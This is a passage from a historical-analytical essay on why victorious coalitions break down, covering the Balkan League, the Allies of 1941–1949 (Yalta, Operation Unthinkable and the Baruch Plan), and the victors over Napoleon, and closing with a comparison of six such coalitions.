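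Russia had threatened to abandon whichever side defied it, and it left Bulgaria to face its enemies alone. This let Serbia keep land that the treaty had assigned to Bulgaria. Serbia had avoided Russia's threat by accepting arbitration, but it never had to obey a ruling. Russia also lost Bulgaria, its most important ally in the region, which turned to Germany and Austria-Hungary for help.

### What keeping the treaty would have required

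If Serbia and Bulgaria had fully kept their treaty, they would have ruled the conquered land together and divided it by the end of August 1913. Serbia would have had to withdraw its army from towns it had held since the autumn, although it had gained no port. It would also have had a much stronger neighbour, since Bulgaria would have kept Adrianople and most of Thrace as well. Bulgaria would have had to wait for the arbitration award without knowing whether Serbia would obey it. In June Bulgaria proposed that mixed forces occupy the land it claimed while the talks went on, which would have made it harder for Serbia to keep that land. Keeping the treaty would still not have settled who owned Salonica, because Greece and Bulgaria had never agreed on that.

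The allies could fairly easily have written a clause moving the line south by a fixed distance if Serbia had no Adriatic port when peace came. They had good reason to foresee that Serbia might not get one, since Austria-Hungary's hostility was one of Milovanović's main reasons for seeking the alliance. An outsider could easily have checked whether Serbia had a port.

Unequal contributions would have been harder to deal with. A rule based on the number of soldiers in Macedonia would have rewarded Serbia for sending troops there but given Bulgaria no credit for fighting in Thrace. It might also have encouraged each ally to keep its men near the land it wanted, even when they were needed elsewhere. A rule based on casualties would have rewarded mistakes that got soldiers killed. The allies might instead have agreed to share unexpected gains in fixed proportions, but they would still have had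 to compare the value of a port, a fortress and a mountain district.

More clauses might also have kept the alliance from forming. Bulgarian leaders had struggled to accept even the original line, and they kept the treaty secret from a public that opposed any partition of Macedonia. A clause also could not force an army to leave. A coastal clause might still have helped, because it would have moved the agreed border closer to where the Serbian army already stood and left Serbia with less to hand over. But Bulgaria would then have had to accept the loss when it believed it could win a war.

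The best time to renegotiate was probably while the Ottomans were still fighting. In February 1913 Pašić suggested that the two governments revise the treaty without involving the public or the great powers. Bulgaria still needed Serbian help at Adrianople, and a quarrel would have been dangerous for both countries. The Bulgarian prime minister, Ivan Geshov, chose to delay. By the time he and Pašić met at the border on 2 June, Pašić had read his demands to parliament and Geshov had resigned.

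## The Allies of the Second World War, 1941–1949

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain quarrelled over what they had won from Germany, but unlike the Balkan allies they never went to war with one another. By the end of 1949, they had split Germany in two, the United States and Britain had formed a military alliance against the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Of the cases Davis examined, he found that this one best fits the balance-of-power argument. The political scientist William Riker used it to support his claim that coalitions that win total wars soon collapse.

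### Promises made while Germany was still fighting

Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1941, three weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, that neither would make a separate peace. In a treaty of May 1942 they extended the alliance for twenty years and promised to seek no territory for themselves. But in December 1941 Stalin had already proposed to the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that their countries divide Europe into spheres of influence, which would have greatly enlarged the Soviet Union.

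The worst wartime quarrel concerned when the Western Allies would open a second front by landing in France. Until they did, Soviet troops had to do most of the fighting against Germany. A joint statement in June 1942 announced a "full understanding" about a second front that year, but Churchill privately told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in a note that he could promise nothing. The Western Allies were short of landing craft and feared a costly failure, so they landed in North Africa and then in Italy instead. Stalin wrote to Churchill in June 1943 that the delays were straining his government's confidence in its allies. Raymond Aron, whom Davis quotes, observed that each partner wants to help win a war "without weakening itself in relation to its allies". Stalin could easily suspect that the British and Americans were preserving their own strength at Soviet expense.

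At Tehran in late 1943, the Western Allies promised to land in France the following May, and Stalin promised to launch an offensive in the east at about the same time. The Western Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, and the Soviet army attacked in Belarus about two weeks later. Both sides gained from keeping this agreement, because German divisions fighting on one front could not reinforce the other.

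As the Germans retreated, the Allies had to decide who would control the countries they left. Churchill went to Moscow in October 1944, worried that Soviet troops would sweep into Athens. According to *Operation Unthinkable*, a talk by the historian Jonathan Walker for Britain's National Archives, Churchill pushed a note across the table with percentages of influence in several countries, and Stalin ticked it. Molotov then bargained with Eden for larger shares in Hungary and Bulgaria.

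| Country | Soviet share in the note | Soviet share after bargaining | Strongest Allied army there in 1945 | Government in 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 90% | 90% | Soviet | Communist |
| Bulgaria | 75% | 80% | Soviet | Communist |
| Hungary | 50% | 80% | Soviet | Communist |
| Yugoslavia | 50% | 50% | Yugoslav communist partisans | Communist, but hostile to Stalin |
| Greece | 10% | 10% | British | Anti-communist |

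Nobody defined "influence" or explained how to measure it. The agreement was self-enforcing only where it matched the positions of the armies. Stalin kept to it in Greece, where he stayed out of the fighting between British troops and the communist-led resistance that December. Intervening would have meant a quarrel with Britain over a country his army had not reached, while Germany was still undefeated. Britain had no troops in Hungary, so its 20 per cent share gave it no real say there.

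### Poland at Yalta

Churchill left Poland off the note because he wanted it to remain relatively free. By February 1945, when he, Stalin and Roosevelt met at Yalta, Soviet troops held most of the country and Stalin had set up a communist-led government. They agreed to move Poland's eastern border west, which gave the Soviet Union a large area, and to compensate Poland with German land. They also agreed that the existing government would take in other democratic leaders and hold "free and unfettered elections" as soon as possible.

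Like the Spanish king's grants in Peru, these terms were incomplete. They did not specify how many outsiders would join the government or who would judge whether the elections were free. The Americans had wanted the three powers' ambassadors to observe the voting but gave this up when the Soviet side objected. Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, warned him that the Russians could stretch the wording a very long way without technically breaking it. Roosevelt replied that it was the best he could do. He also wanted Soviet help against Japan, and promised Stalin gains in the Far East in return.

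In March 1945 Soviet police invited sixteen leaders of the Polish underground to talks and arrested them. Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died in April, joined Churchill in demanding a more representative Polish government. Stalin replied on 24 April that Poland bordered the Soviet Union, not Britain or the United States. He added that nobody had consulted him about the governments of Belgium and Greece, and that he had not tried to interfere there because he understood how much they mattered to British security.

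Stalin wanted a friendly Polish government, and the Western Allies wanted the Poles to choose their own. Those aims were hard to combine because Stalin had divided Poland with Hitler in 1939, and a freely elected government would probably have been hostile to him. Even a friendly one could not have bound its successors to remain so. A few non-communists joined the communist-led government in June 1945, the Western Allies recognised it in July, and the communists rigged the election they held in January 1947.

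### Reparations and the division of Germany

The Allies also had to divide what was left of German industry. At Yalta, Stalin and Roosevelt accepted 20 billion dollars, half of it for the Soviet Union, as a basis for discussing reparations, but Churchill would not agree to any figure. Soviet engineers soon stripped factories in the areas their army occupied and sent the machinery home.

At Potsdam in the summer of 1945, the leaders agreed that each power would take reparations mainly from its own occupation zone. The Soviet Union would also receive a quarter of the industrial equipment that the western zones did not need for a peacetime economy, 10 per cent free and 15 per cent in exchange for food, coal and other goods. The equipment was due within two years, but the Soviet Union could spread its deliveries over five. The Western Allies would therefore deliver much of their side first, as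 Antony had done with his ships at Tarentum.

The leaders also promised to treat Germany as a single economic unit, which was difficult when each power was taking what it wanted from its own zone. In May 1946 the American military governor, Lucius Clay, stopped deliveries from his zone because the occupiers had not agreed on a common plan for German imports and exports. The United States and Britain merged their zones economically in January 1947. When the Western powers introduced a new currency in June 1948, Stalin blocked the land routes to the western part of Berlin. Western aircraft supplied the city until he lifted the blockade in May 1949. Separate West and East German states followed later that year.

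Davis points out that the victors still divided the spoils despite their quarrel, since they divided Germany. Partition probably suited both sides better than the alternatives, because a united Germany might one day have joined the other side, and no German government could reliably promise to stay neutral forever.

### Operation Unthinkable

Churchill wrote in his memoirs that "the main bond of common danger" had vanished overnight (quoted in Gateway to Russia's *How the West planned to crush the USSR immediately after WWII*). When Germany surrendered in May 1945, Western troops stood up to 150 miles inside the area the Allies had assigned to the Soviet Union. Churchill wanted them to stay there until Stalin gave way on Poland. The Americans preferred to keep the agreement, and the troops withdrew in July.

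Meanwhile, Churchill had asked his military planners to study an attack on the Soviet Union, to begin on 1 July. In the Joint Planning Staff's *Operation Unthinkable* (1945), dated 22 May, the planners assumed that the British and American publics would fully support the war, that Polish troops and German manpower would help, and that the Soviet Union would ally with Japan. The aim was to impose the will of the United States and the British Empire on Russia, even if that will amounted to no more than "a square deal for Poland".

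The planners believed that only about a third of Soviet divisions were of a high standard. But the Soviet army outnumbered the Western forces in central Europe by about three to one, so a decisive Western victory there was most unlikely. A quick, limited success might persuade Stalin to accept Western terms, but he could start fighting again whenever he chose. The planners faced a commitment problem, because they could not rely on a beaten Stalin to keep his promises once his army recovered. Only total war offered lasting results. They could not forecast who would win it, but they were certain that victory would take a very long time and saw virtually no limit to how far into Russia the Allies might have to go.

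Walker puts the forces at 47 Western divisions against 170 Soviet ones. On 8 June the Chiefs of Staff told Churchill that a short attack into Poland would fail and lead to total war, and that the Americans would tire of it. Churchill then asked for a plan to defend Britain in case Soviet troops reached the Atlantic coast. The British had not consulted the Americans about the attack, and Walker doubts that Truman would have joined.

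Stalin had good reasons to avoid war too. The Soviet Union had lost more than 25 million people and about a third of its national wealth. British officials did not think he wanted to conquer the continent. A War Cabinet (1944) report found no evidence that Soviet leaders desired "wholesale domination", and in December of that year intelligence officers predicted that Soviet leaders would mainly seek security. The *Report of Joint Intelligence Sub Committee* (1946) still treated this forecast as a useful starting point, though it admitted that the evidence was limited and partly conjecture.

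The Soviet Union was certain to build atomic bombs in time, which gave the United States a possible reason to attack while it still had a monopoly. In Powell's terms, however, even a large shift in power need not have led to war, because war would have destroyed so much. The United States had fewer than twenty bombs in 1947, and Soviet troops could have overrun much of Europe in response to an attack. Many American officials also expected the monopoly to last for years. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that Soviet industry was too primitive and Soviet uranium too poor for a quick success.

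Two other partners in the wider war did return to full-scale fighting. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists had suspended their civil war in 1937 to resist Japan, although Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941. After Japan's defeat, the American general George Marshall arranged a ceasefire and then, in February 1946, an agreement to combine their forces into an army of fifty Nationalist divisions and ten Communist ones. The Communists would have been outnumbered in an army led by their rivals, with only the Americans to protect them. Neither side carried out the merger. Full-scale war resumed that summer, and the Communists had won the mainland by the end of 1949. The Soviet Union and the Western Allies could each keep their own state without a war, but both Chinese parties wanted to govern the same one.

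### The Baruch Plan

The former allies tried to agree on how to control the atomic bomb before they were fully divided. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve countries to find ways to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. This was an early attempt at a verifiable commitment, since each country would have had to show the others that it was not building bombs.

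A ban on atomic weapons would be hard to check because most of the steps in producing atomic power are also needed to make a bomb. American advisers led by David Lilienthal, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspecting national plants would not be enough. In March 1946 they proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant outside the authority would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what a government intended. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the system broke down. The advisers estimated that a government that seized a plant would need about a year to produce a bomb, which would give the others time to go to war.

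Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to represent the United States on the commission, thought a warning was not enough. He presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946, in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). It called for swift and certain punishment of violators, which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could not veto. He said a country giving up "winning weapons" needed more than words to reassure it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

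Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later with a plan that reversed the order. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported home that evening that he had proposed a convention to ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, and a committee to work on inspection and sanctions.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium | All countries ban atomic weapons |
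| Inspection | Starts before the United States gives up its bombs | Left to further negotiation |
| Existing bombs | Disposed of once control is effective, with no date set | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | No veto | National laws, with the veto kept for any action by the Security Council |
| Side that takes the main risk first | Soviet Union | United States |

### Why neither side would go first

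Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime science, argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, quotes a letter in which Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until other countries could not arm against the United States. The Soviet proposal gave Truman no way to check whether they were arming. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listed earlier weapons bans that had failed, according to *Soviet's Proposal* (Papers Past).

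The sequence the Americans proposed was just as unattractive to Stalin. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium deposits. Baruch was asking it to show both at the start, after which the United States could decide whether to continue. Foreign inspectors might also discover Soviet military weaknesses and targets. Meanwhile, the Americans would keep their bombs and could make more. Lilienthal's group had assured American readers that the United States would be ahead if the system collapsed during the transition, because all the working plants were on its territory.

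The Americans never set a date for giving up their bombs. They said this should happen when the safeguards clearly protected every country, and the commission would decide when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union had little support on the commission. Britain, Canada, China, Brazil and Mexico had all supported Baruch on the day Gromyko made his proposal. Less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini in the Pacific.

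Baruch and Gromyko argued most about the veto, though it was probably the least important issue between them. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. The threat of war was the only real sanction against a great power, and removing the veto would not have created an outside enforcer. Wu describes a 1947 Soviet amendment that would have let the control body make some decisions by majority vote. The American side did not explore it.

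Taking turns in small steps often makes an exchange safer. Suppose that a completed agreement is worth 10 to each side, and that a side that carries out its whole part first loses 15 if the other does nothing in return. It should go first only if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to follow. If the two alternate in ten equal steps, neither has more than 1.5 at risk at any time. The United States could have dismantled its bombs one by one, but the Soviet Union could not have taken back the locations of its mines and laboratories once inspectors had seen them. The Americans also could not have unlearned how to make a bomb. The meaning of "destruction" caused trouble too, because the nuclear fuel from a dismantled bomb can be used in another.

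Zaidi and Dafoe see this as an example of a general obstacle to arms control. Inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may also give it enough information to threaten the other. They think the failure had so many causes that better diplomacy would probably not have prevented it.

### What the Soviet cables add

Cables from Stalin's files show that he and Molotov followed the talks closely. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes how Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned in October 1946 that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov suggested adding a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved it two days later.

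The change did not produce an agreement. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as the *New York Herald Tribune* reported in an article reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. In later talks, it accepted periodic inspections of declared plants but refused permanent inspectors on its soil, and its proposals hardly dealt with secret plants. According to a parliamentary paper of 1949 in the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet delegation eventually offered to let the ban and the controls start at the same time, but the sides still disagreed about how much control was necessary. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped in November.

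Stalin may never have intended to accept any plan. He had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up the bomb, and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If that was his reason, the arms race was at least partly a commitment problem, since each leader armed because he expected the other to. But Stalin may also have wanted the bomb for the power and prestige it would bring him, in which case no system of inspection would have been enough.

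### Why the alliance broke down

One group of historians blames Soviet expansion. Stalin imposed communist governments on the countries his army occupied, and Western leaders feared that he would go further. The British assessment had changed completely by March 1948, when the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the Cabinet that the Soviet government was actively preparing to extend its hold over the rest of continental Europe (his paper is excerpted in The National Archives' *Threat to Western Civilisation*, 1948). If Stalin wanted to control these countries for their own sake, his aims conflicted with those of the Western Allies, and better guarantees would not have removed the conflict.

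Other historians, such as William Appleman Williams, blame American policy more. They argue that the United States wanted a world open to its trade and used its wealth to get it. Truman abruptly cut wartime aid to the Soviet Union in May 1945, and the Baruch Plan would have kept the American nuclear monopoly during the transition to international control. This explanation too is mainly about a conflict of aims, because an open world economy was incompatible with the closed one Stalin was building in Eastern Europe.

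A third explanation is that each side frightened the other by trying to protect itself. Germany had invaded Russia twice in thirty years, and Stalin wanted friendly states in between. Each state he took over made the West more afraid, and Western measures such as the rebuilding of West Germany alarmed him. This is a commitment problem, because Stalin could not prove that he would stop at Poland, and the Americans could not prove that they would never use Poland or Germany against him. Wu mentions one historian's suggestion that the United States might have obtained inspections by recognising a Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe, though nobody can test it.

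Davis thinks the conflict of aims mattered more. The Americans did not try to stop the Soviet Union from gaining territory. In the autumn of 1945 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, offered to let it guide its neighbours' foreign and defence policies if it allowed them free elections and open trade. Churchill sided with the United States, the stronger of his two partners, which is the opposite of what a simple balance-of-power theory predicts. Davis doubts that a democratic Soviet Union would have rigged elections across Eastern Europe or seen Britain and the United States as such a threat. But this thought experiment does not fully separate the explanations, because a democratic Soviet Union might also have found it easier to make believable promises.

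In Fearon's terms, conflicting aims are enough to explain why the allies became rivals, but not why they spent so much on weapons that both might have done without. The commitment problem explains that spending more convincingly. Reliable inspection might have reduced the fear of a secret bomb, but it would have helped much less with Poland, because Western governments already knew that the elections there were not free.

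## The victors over Napoleon, 1814–1854

Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia defeated the French emperor Napoleon in April 1814. Like the Allies of the Second World War, they quarrelled over the spoils almost at once. Within nine months, two of them made a secret treaty against the other two. But they settled that quarrel and kept cooperating, and no two of them fought each other until 1854.

### The Treaty of Chaumont

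Napoleon had survived several earlier coalitions, partly because their members made peace with him one at a time. The four powers tried to prevent this in the Treaty of Chaumont, dated 1 March 1814, when their armies were already in France. According to the text in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to negotiate separately. Britain would pay the other three £5 million for that year in monthly instalments, so an ally that left the war early would risk losing the rest. Each power could also post officers with the others' armies to report home on the fighting.

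The treaty also applied after the war. For twenty years, if France attacked one of the four, each of the others would send 60,000 men within two months. Britain could send money instead, at £20 a year for each infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman, which came to £1.3 million for the full force. Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, calls a commitment of this length unprecedented.

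When the four allies made peace with France in May 1814, they had not agreed how to divide most of the land they were taking from Napoleon. In a secret clause of the treaty, they agreed only that the four of them would decide.

### The quarrel over Poland and Saxony

They met that autumn at the Congress of Vienna. The hardest disputes concerned the Duchy of Warsaw, a Polish state that Napoleon had created, and Saxony, a German kingdom whose ruler had stayed on Napoleon's side too long.

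| Power | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nearly all of the Duchy of Warsaw, as a Polish kingdom under the Tsar | Most of the duchy |
| Prussia | All of Saxony, to make up for the Polish lands it had lost | Roughly half of Saxony, Posen in western Poland, and land on the Rhine |
| Austria | Russia kept at a distance, and Saxony as a buffer against Prussia | Galicia in southern Poland, Lombardy and Venetia in Italy, and a smaller Saxony as a buffer |
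| Britain | Strong states between France and Russia, and control of the sea | An enlarged Netherlands on France's border, and captured colonies with naval bases |

Tsar Alexander I already had an army in Poland. He told the French foreign minister, Talleyrand, that he had 200,000 men there and added, "Let them drive me out if they can!" By early December, Austria and Britain had given up trying to change his mind.

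Saxony then became more important to Austria. Austria's foreign minister, Metternich, did not want Prussia to expand along its northern border when Russia had just moved closer in the east. The Prussian chancellor, Hardenberg, proposed giving the king of Saxony a new kingdom near the French border. Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, notes that the objection to this plan was that the new state would be too weak to hold back France, and that nobody objected to moving a king.

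At the end of December, Hardenberg threatened war. On 3 January 1815, Austria, Britain and France signed a secret defensive treaty in which each promised 150,000 men if Prussia or Russia attacked. Austria and Britain were now prepared to fight their allies with the help of France, the enemy they had all just defeated.

The crisis ended quickly because Alexander had what he wanted in Poland and would not fight for Prussia's claim to Saxony. He joined the others in pressing Hardenberg to accept less. Prussia could not fight three powers alone, and received land on the Rhine as compensation. The final division left Russia with most of the land its army occupied, whereas the border that Serbia and Bulgaria agreed on in 1912 did not match where their armies ended up.

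### Napoleon's return and the congresses

Napoleon escaped from exile and landed in France on 1 March 1815. The four powers again promised 150,000 men each, and agreed to fight until he was "absolutely unable to create disturbance", according to Hansard. Napoleon found a copy of the secret treaty in Paris and sent it to Alexander, hoping to split the allies, but Alexander stayed with them. British, Prussian and other allied troops defeated Napoleon at Waterloo in June.

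The victors then had to decide how harshly to treat France. Prussia wanted to take Alsace and Lorraine. The British commander, the Duke of Wellington, argued that if France lost too much, it would go to war again at the first good opportunity. Davis explains that Alexander also wanted to keep France strong because he expected fear of it to keep Austria and Prussia from pursuing independent policies in central Europe. The allies settled on the French borders of 1790, a payment of 700 million francs and a temporary occupation.

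On the same day, 20 November 1815, the four powers signed the Quadruple Alliance. They renewed their promises against France and agreed to meet regularly to discuss "the maintenance of the Peace of Europe". At the first of these meetings, at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, they agreed to withdraw their troops from France early and admitted France to their meetings as a fifth great power. They also renewed the alliance of four against France, and told the French government so in confidence.

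Historians call this practice of managing disputes together the Concert of Europe. Lascurettes lists twenty-six meetings. Rulers or foreign ministers attended fewer than ten, and the rest were conferences of ambassadors.

The partners soon disagreed about what the alliance was for. After revolutions in Spain and Naples in 1820, Austria, Russia and Prussia claimed a right to reverse, by force if necessary, any revolution that threatened other states. The British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, replied that this could not be a general rule. His successor, George Canning, welcomed the split: "Every nation for itself and God for us all!" Even so, Britain, Russia and France cooperated to create an independent Greece, and all five powers negotiated the independence of Belgium.

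Kalevi Holsti, whose figures Slantchev quotes, counted twenty wars among the great powers from 1715 to 1814 but only one, the Crimean War, during the Concert.

### Why the victors stayed at peace

Fear of France helped keep the peace at first, as Phillips and Wolford's finding about dangerous enemies would suggest. The allies strengthened France's neighbours so that it could not easily expand again. But this fear cannot explain forty years of peace, because Austria and Britain turned to France for help within nine months of defeating it, and Britain worked closely with it over Belgium in the 1830s.

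The cost of the wars is not a sufficient explanation either. High costs widen the range of peaceful deals that states will accept, as in Fearon's example, but Prussia threatened a new war before 1814 was over. Slantchev adds that governments still went to war after other long wars, such as those that ended in 1648 and 1763, and that memories of a painful war fade as the economy recovers.

Many historians have credited a balance of power in which no victor could dominate. The armies of 1816 do not fit this well:

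| Power | Soldiers in 1816 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 800,000 | 52% |
| Britain | 255,000 | 17% |
| Austria | 220,000 | 14% |
| France | 132,000 | 9% |
| Prussia | 130,000 | 8% |

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, Russia could have eliminated all the other powers because it had more than half of the soldiers. Troop numbers exaggerate Russia's advantage, because its army was less prepared than its size suggests and Britain had by far the strongest navy. Still, the historian Paul Schroeder, in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, argues that Britain dominated western Europe and Russia dominated the east. The other powers tolerated this because Britain and Russia seldom used their full strength and left them smaller areas of influence.

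Russia was dominant enough that it sometimes acted as an outside enforcer between the weaker victors. In 1850 Russian opposition helped make Prussia back down in a dispute with Austria over the German state of Hesse-Kassel. After the Crimean War, a weakened Russia largely withdrew from European affairs, and Austria and Prussia fought each other in 1866.

Regular meetings probably prevented some misunderstandings. The political scientist Dan Lindley, whom Slantchev cites, found that meetings made threats clearer, so governments were less likely to start a war by miscalculating. But many meetings were bitter, and the peace lasted for three decades after rulers and foreign ministers had largely stopped attending. Ambassadors kept holding conferences after 1856, but these did not prevent the wars of the next fifteen years. A government can learn at a meeting what a partner wants now, but it gets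 less assurance about what that partner will do once it is stronger.

### Ikenberry on self-restraint

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that the strongest victor in a major war may have reason to limit its own power. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or use its temporary advantage to build a lasting order. Weaker states will join such an order only if they expect the leader neither to dominate nor to desert them. The leader can reassure them by accepting shared rules and institutions that make its power harder to abuse. It gives up some immediate gains, but the others are more likely to keep cooperating after its advantage has shrunk.

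Institutions are one possible answer to the commitment problem, if they are hard to escape. Ikenberry finds only a limited version of this in 1815. The alliance gave the powers a way to restrain each other, but they failed to agree on a general guarantee of Europe's borders. He thinks democracies make more believable commitments, because outsiders can watch them make decisions and one leader cannot easily reverse those decisions. Of the four victors, only Britain had a powerful parliament, while Russian policy depended heavily on the Tsar.

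Russia sometimes restrained itself. After defeating the Ottoman Empire in 1829, it left the Sultan on his throne, although the other powers could have done little to stop it from going further. But the treaties do not seem to have forced anyone to show restraint. A British memorandum of 1818 said that every state could respond to a breach of the settlement, but that the treaties obliged none of them to.

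### Schroeder and a sceptic

Schroeder thinks governments had learned from the Napoleonic Wars that conquest could not make them secure, so they accepted painful compromises in return for rights that the others would respect. They still competed, but for influence rather than for territory or the destruction of a rival. He compares the politics of the late eighteenth century to high-stakes poker and that of the Concert to contract bridge, a game played with partners.

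Slantchev objects that Schroeder infers a change of attitude from peaceful behaviour and then uses that change to explain the behaviour. It is also unclear why governments would have unlearned the lesson by the 1850s. Slantchev argues that they wanted much the same things as before, but that the division of land had made war less attractive. The two strongest powers had most of what they wanted. If a weaker power tried to take more, at least one other power had both a reason to resist and the strength to do so, which made the settlement self-enforcing.

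Belgium is his best example. When the Belgians rebelled against Dutch rule in 1830, Prussia might have intervened for the Dutch king, and France might have annexed part of the country. France warned Prussia to stay out, and Prussia also refused to let Russian troops cross its territory. The French government knew that annexing much of Belgium would mean war with the rest of Europe. It sent troops to drive out the Dutch in 1831 and 1832, but withdrew them both times. When France asked for a small change to its border, Britain refused, and France settled for the demolition of some forts.

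Greece fits less well, because no coalition was likely to stop Russia there. Slantchev answers that Russia held back to protect a European settlement that suited it. This is plausible, but it means Russia gave up an available gain to preserve the wider order, which is close to what Ikenberry describes. Jennifer Mitzen, whom Lascurettes quotes, adds that the victors did not expect the new map to keep the peace, so they also agreed to meet.

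The division of land probably did the most to prevent war, since it left the powers best able to overturn the settlement with little reason to try. The meetings made it easier to adjust the borders without a fight. But neither could deal with every later change. Prussia had not particularly wanted its new land on the Rhine, but the coal there helped it industrialise and, half a century later, challenge Austria. The settlement also left out the Ottoman Empire, which had not been among the defeated powers, so the victors had no agreed rules for handling its decline.

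Lascurettes argues that the revolutions of 1848 weakened the Concert by removing the last of its founders and making their successors more dependent on public opinion. In 1853 Russia demanded the right to protect Orthodox Christians under Ottoman rule. The Sultan, encouraged by Britain and France, resisted and declared war on Russia, which began the Crimean War. Britain and France joined him in March 1854. Austria supported them without fighting, and Prussia stayed neutral.

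### Three meanings of breakdown

William Riker counted this coalition, too, among those that collapsed soon after victory. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), he reasoned that a coalition is valuable because its members can win something from outsiders. Total victory removes the losers, so the winners can only gain at each other's expense. The secret treaty of January 1815 fits this argument very well. Davis replies that the alliance survived the quarrel and lasted in some form until the Crimean War.

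They disagree largely because "breakdown" can mean three different things:

| Meaning | Definition | Victors over Napoleon |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Partners threaten or prepare to fight each other | Winter of 1814–1815 |
| End of the alliance | Partners stop supporting each other as allies and do not resume | Disputed: the early 1820s, or between 1848 and 1856 |
| War | Partners' armed forces fight each other | 1854 |

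An alliance can survive a crisis. The promises made at Chaumont were still in force in January 1815, and the four powers acted on them together that March. An alliance can also end without a war, as the one between the Soviet Union and the Western Allies did after 1945.

Which coalition looks more successful depends on whether "breaking up" means ending the alliance or going to war. The victors over Napoleon remained allies for much longer than the victors over Hitler. But Britain and Russia eventually fought each other in the Crimea, while the Soviet Union never went to war with Britain or the United States.

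## What the six cases share, and how typical they are

The same few facts describe all six coalitions:

| Coalition | Main promise | What backed it | Outside enforcer | What changed after victory | Could the enemy return? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's generals | Each keeps his provinces | Oaths to the royal heirs, later marriages | None | A victor gained the loser's army or lands | Partly: Demetrius still had a fleet after Ipsus | Repeated wars, then three lasting kingdoms |
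| Second Triumvirate | Joint rule, with separate provinces | A law, written contracts, marriages | None, though soldiers sometimes forced a settlement | Octavian took over Lepidus's army | No, once Sextus had lost | War from 32 BC, then one ruler |
| Pizarro and Almagro | A partnership, later separate provinces | Royal grants and a religious oath | The king of Spain, months away | Almagro found nothing in Chile and claimed Cuzco | Yes: Manco besieged Cuzco | War in 1537–1538 |
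| Balkan League | A border across Macedonia | A written treaty | The Tsar, as arbitrator | Serbia got no port but held Bulgaria's share | Partly: the Ottomans retook Adrianople | War a month after the peace |
| Allies of the Second World War | Free elections in Poland, joint control of Germany | Conference agreements | None | Soviet troops held eastern Europe, and the United States had the atomic bomb | Not soon: the Allies occupied Germany | Alliance over by 1949, but no war among the three leading powers |
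| Victors over Napoleon | Mutual defence, and a joint decision on the spoils | Treaties, subsidies, later regular meetings | None, though Russia sometimes restrained weaker powers | Russia held most of Poland | Yes: Napoleon came back in 1815 | Crisis in 1815, then peace until 1854 |

### Common features

None of the coalitions had an enforcer both strong enough to punish the partners and close enough to do it in time. The Spanish king and the Tsar came closest to filling this role, but in both cases war began before a final ruling.

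Holding territory usually mattered more than the wording of an agreement, as in southern Syria, Macedonia and Poland. Agreements tended to last if they confirmed the armies' positions and to fail if they required an army to leave. The withdrawal of Western troops from the Soviet zone of Germany in July 1945 was an exception.

Partners who delivered first often got nothing in return, as happened to Octavian, Antony and Almagro. The exchanges that worked, such as the Allied offensives of June 1944 and Alvarado's sale of his ships in Peru, needed less trust.

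Victory also changed the partners' relative strength, sometimes through the spoils themselves, and their earlier agreements made no allowance for this.

### Differences

The partners who went to war mostly wanted something that only one of them could hold, such as Rome, Cuzco or the towns of Macedonia. The Allies of 1945 quarrelled mainly over other countries, and each could keep its own state without defeating the others.

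A dangerous enemy did not always keep the partners together. It kept the victors over Napoleon united in 1815, and Antony and Octavian while Sextus Pompey was strong, but not Pizarro and Almagro during Manco Inca's uprising.

The six coalitions differ in too many ways to tell from them which difference decided the outcome. The Allies of 1945 had no enforcer and no enemy likely to return soon, yet they did not go to war with each other. This may be because they were separate states, because another war would have done enormous damage, or both.

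### How often victors fight each other

Phillips and Wolford count twenty-six coalitions that have won wars since 1815, and in twelve of them (46 per cent) members later fought each other. By that test, five of the six coalitions in the table broke down. The exception is the coalition against Hitler, but only if China is left out and just the three leading members are counted, because Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950.

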